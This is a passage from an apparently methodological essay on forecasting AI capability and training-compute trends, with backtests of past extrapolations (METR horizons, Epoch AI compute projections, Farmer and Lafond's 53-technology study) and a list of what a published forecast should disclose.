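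Overlapping forecasts provide even less evidence than the same number of separate forecasts would. Four-quarter forecasts made in June and September share three of their four quarters. In a random walk, those shared shocks alone give the two errors a correlation of 0.75. The five four-quarter forecasts in the table cover only two separate years. For the same reason, the miss in the fourth quarter of 2026 is only partly new evidence, because the random walk was 7.2 points too low and 2.0 of those points had already appeared in the third quarter.

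Malo and colleagues fitted METR's trend to frontier models released before February 2025 and compared it with eight later models. All eight had longer time horizons than the trend predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of eight positive errors would be 1 in 256. But the errors may not be independent, because a single lasting acceleration would put all eight models above the old line. The backtest is strong evidence that the old line was too low, but it is closer to one observation of a break in the trend than to eight.

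These tests also use data that no forecaster had at the time. The example's 2024 scores come from an index that Epoch AI estimated in 2026, using benchmark results that arrived later. A backtest on saved past editions of the index would be fairer, but the ECI is too new for such a test to go back far.

### Backtests on 53 technologies

Pooling data from many technologies is one way to compensate for a short series. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk with drift on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 yearly values. At each past date, they estimated the drift and the size of the shocks from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast every later year in the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, including 6,391 for no more than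 20 years ahead.

To compare technologies that improve at different speeds, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated standard deviation of that technology's yearly changes. Under the random walk, the expected square of this scaled error is

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (h + h²/m)

The first factor accounts for estimating the standard deviation from m steps. The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The missing ingredient was positive autocorrelation. They therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next step:

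yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

where vₜ is the new shock and θ is the share that carries over. With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the errors across nearly the whole range up to 20 years. Averaging direct estimates of θ from the individual series gave only 0.25, which did not produce large enough errors. The higher value may partly stand in for something else, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond could not determine whether the model was correctly specified.

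With θ = 0.63, successive steps have a correlation of 0.45, not far from the 0.54 in the ECI record. The approximate formula for this case leaves the ECI's one-quarter interval at ±4.9 but widens the one-year interval from ±10.9 to ±14.0 and the two-year interval from ±17.1 to ±22.7. This value of θ comes from yearly costs and may not suit quarterly capability scores. Still, thousands of past forecasts support the wider intervals, while the narrower ones assume that steps are independent, which the ECI record does not support.

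The thousands of forecasts overlap heavily. A series of T values produces (T − m − 1)(T − m)/2 of them, so the ECI's 14 values would give 36 forecasts with m = 5. To judge significance, Farmer and Lafond simulated many datasets with the same series lengths, ran the backtest on each, and checked whether the real errors were within the simulated range. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that errors from a single technology are not independent and uses the same method.

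Forecasts also improved when the window grew from 4 to 16 past steps, even though some of the series contained clear breaks. Discarding old data after every apparent change in trend will therefore often reduce accuracy, although the estimated change in the ECI in 2024 is large enough to justify doing so. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. On the fitted line, the standard deviation of yearly changes is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, both in natural logarithms. For the ECI, assuming independent steps, the standard deviation over a year is only 0.4 times the average growth. The scales are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the index may have been unusually steady so far.

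The results may make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full period, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would stall. Even among the remaining technologies, progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years.

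### Past forecasts of training compute

AI compute trends have a short forecasting record. Amodei and Hernandez's doubling time of 3.4 months, which OpenAI published in 2018, equals 11.5-fold growth a year. One can test that rate by projecting it forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after using 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train it. Epoch AI also projected forward from GPT-3, at 4-fold and 5-fold growth a year. The table adds the two rates that Epoch AI found in data from before GPT-3.

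| Growth per year | Source of the rate | GPT-4, March 2023 (10²⁵ FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | All notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4-fold | Trends up to May 2024 | 1 | 4 |
| 5-fold | Trends up to May 2024 | 3 | 8 |
| 6.9-fold | Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.6 | 27 |
| 11.5-fold | OpenAI, 2012 to 2018 | 28 | 165 |
| – | Epoch AI's estimate of the actual compute | 2 | 5 |

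Extrapolating OpenAI's rate overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of 14 and Gemini Ultra's by a factor of 33. By Grok 4 in July 2025, the estimate would be about 160 times too high. The slope may have described 2012 to 2018 fairly well, but growth slowed around when the study appeared, and an interval around the old slope would not have allowed for a slowdown.

The 4-fold and 5-fold projections are within a factor of two of the actual training compute for both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. However, those growth rates come from data up to May 2024, which include both models, so this is a retrodiction and a weaker test than a forecast. A forecaster using only data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold growth. The actual values for both models fall between the resulting projections, but those projections differ by a factor of 8 for GPT-4 and 15 for Gemini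 Ultra.

Epoch AI also published simulations that started from 2022, in which growth slowed towards the pace of Moore's law at an uncertain date. The projection for the largest training run in 2025 was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. At the start of 2025, the largest public estimate for a training run was around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inside the range. Grok 3 passed the upper limit in February, and Grok 4 reached 3.6 times that limit in July. The simulations varied the growth rate and the date of the slowdown, but each path was a smooth curve without shocks, so the range did not allow for a single large jump. Epoch AI described the results as projections of past trends and not as its best prediction.

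### Forecasting the number of large models

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds used in regulation. They counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold (median 165) and 45 to 148 above the higher one (median 81).

The method projects the total compute available for AI, assigns part of it to training, and divides that part among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. It leaves out 2024 because the database was still incomplete. In the median case, total compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold estimate, from an analysis of chip supply and developers' growing share of it, and the 6.3-fold growth in past training data. The 3.4-fold estimate gets three times as much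 weight, a choice the paper calls subjective.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, gives a median projection of around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 and over 200 at the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give about 105 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI's scenarios for the start of 2027 range from about 10 to 80 models, depending mostly on investment and how many developers stay near the frontier.

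Public data are not yet enough to tell which forecast is closer. In the July 2026 table used for the running example, no model released in 2026 has a compute estimate above even 10²⁵ FLOP, because the closed models have no estimates. Scoring either forecast would require estimating the missing values first, and the score would depend heavily on those estimates.

Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models released each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 6 to 35. This count is less sensitive to compute growth because if all developers scale up faster than expected, the threshold rises with them and the count may hardly change. But it still requires compute estimates for closed models.

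### Four curves through the same data

Even a good fit to a large dataset may not determine a forecast. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the forum post mentioned earlier, reanalyses METR's task results with an item response model, a method from educational testing. The model estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The post then fits four growth curves to ability over time and calculates when the 50% horizon crosses one month and 125 years under each. The dates below are means, with 95% credible intervals.

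| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

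The four curve shapes score nearly the same at predicting a result left out of the fit. This score is a poor guide to forecasting because the fit still includes other results from the same AI system and from systems of around the same time, and all four curves pass close to those results. A rolling backtest, like the one Epoch AI used to compare eight curves, tests extrapolation directly, but there are few separate periods to run it on.

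The post also tries a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. A reader who saw only the interval could mistake the author's assumption for a finding. The author warns that all the post's intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as exact.

The forecast also depends on how the 80% horizon is defined. Under linear growth, the horizon reaches one month in February 2029 if the task has average difficulty for its length, but in October 2030 if it is a random task of that length, because the hardest tasks pull down the average success rate. This 20-month difference is larger than the distance from the mean to either end of either interval. In the discussion below the post, a statistician who works with METR says his own Bayesian model gives 80% horizons about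 twice as long as METR's for recent leading models, whereas the post finds much shorter ones. He suspects that the post's model treats errors in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

### What to publish with a forecast

Readers can check a forecast only if they know exactly what it covers. A published forecast of compute or capability should therefore disclose:

- the quantity and the exact date, since "2025" was too vague to score Epoch AI's compute projection
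- the edition of the data, the rule for including models, and a saved copy of the series
- the starting date, the number of lags, any break, and the other models that the forecaster tried
- the probability attached to the interval, and which of the five sources of error it includes
- the backtest errors next to those of a simple baseline, with the number of periods that do not overlap
- how to score the forecast if the index changes or developers stop disclosing compute.

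For the running example, a forecast from July 2026 could read: "On the July 2026 scale, the highest ECI score of any model released by 30 June 2027 will be 172, with a 95% interval from 161 to 183. The method is a random walk with drift, fitted to 13 quarterly steps. The interval covers future shocks and error in the estimated drift, but not breaks, the choice of model or revisions to the index. In eight one-quarter tests since mid-2024, the average miss was 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for a forecast of no change." When the highest score reached 174 in November, the forecaster should have published a new forecast and kept the old one for scoring.
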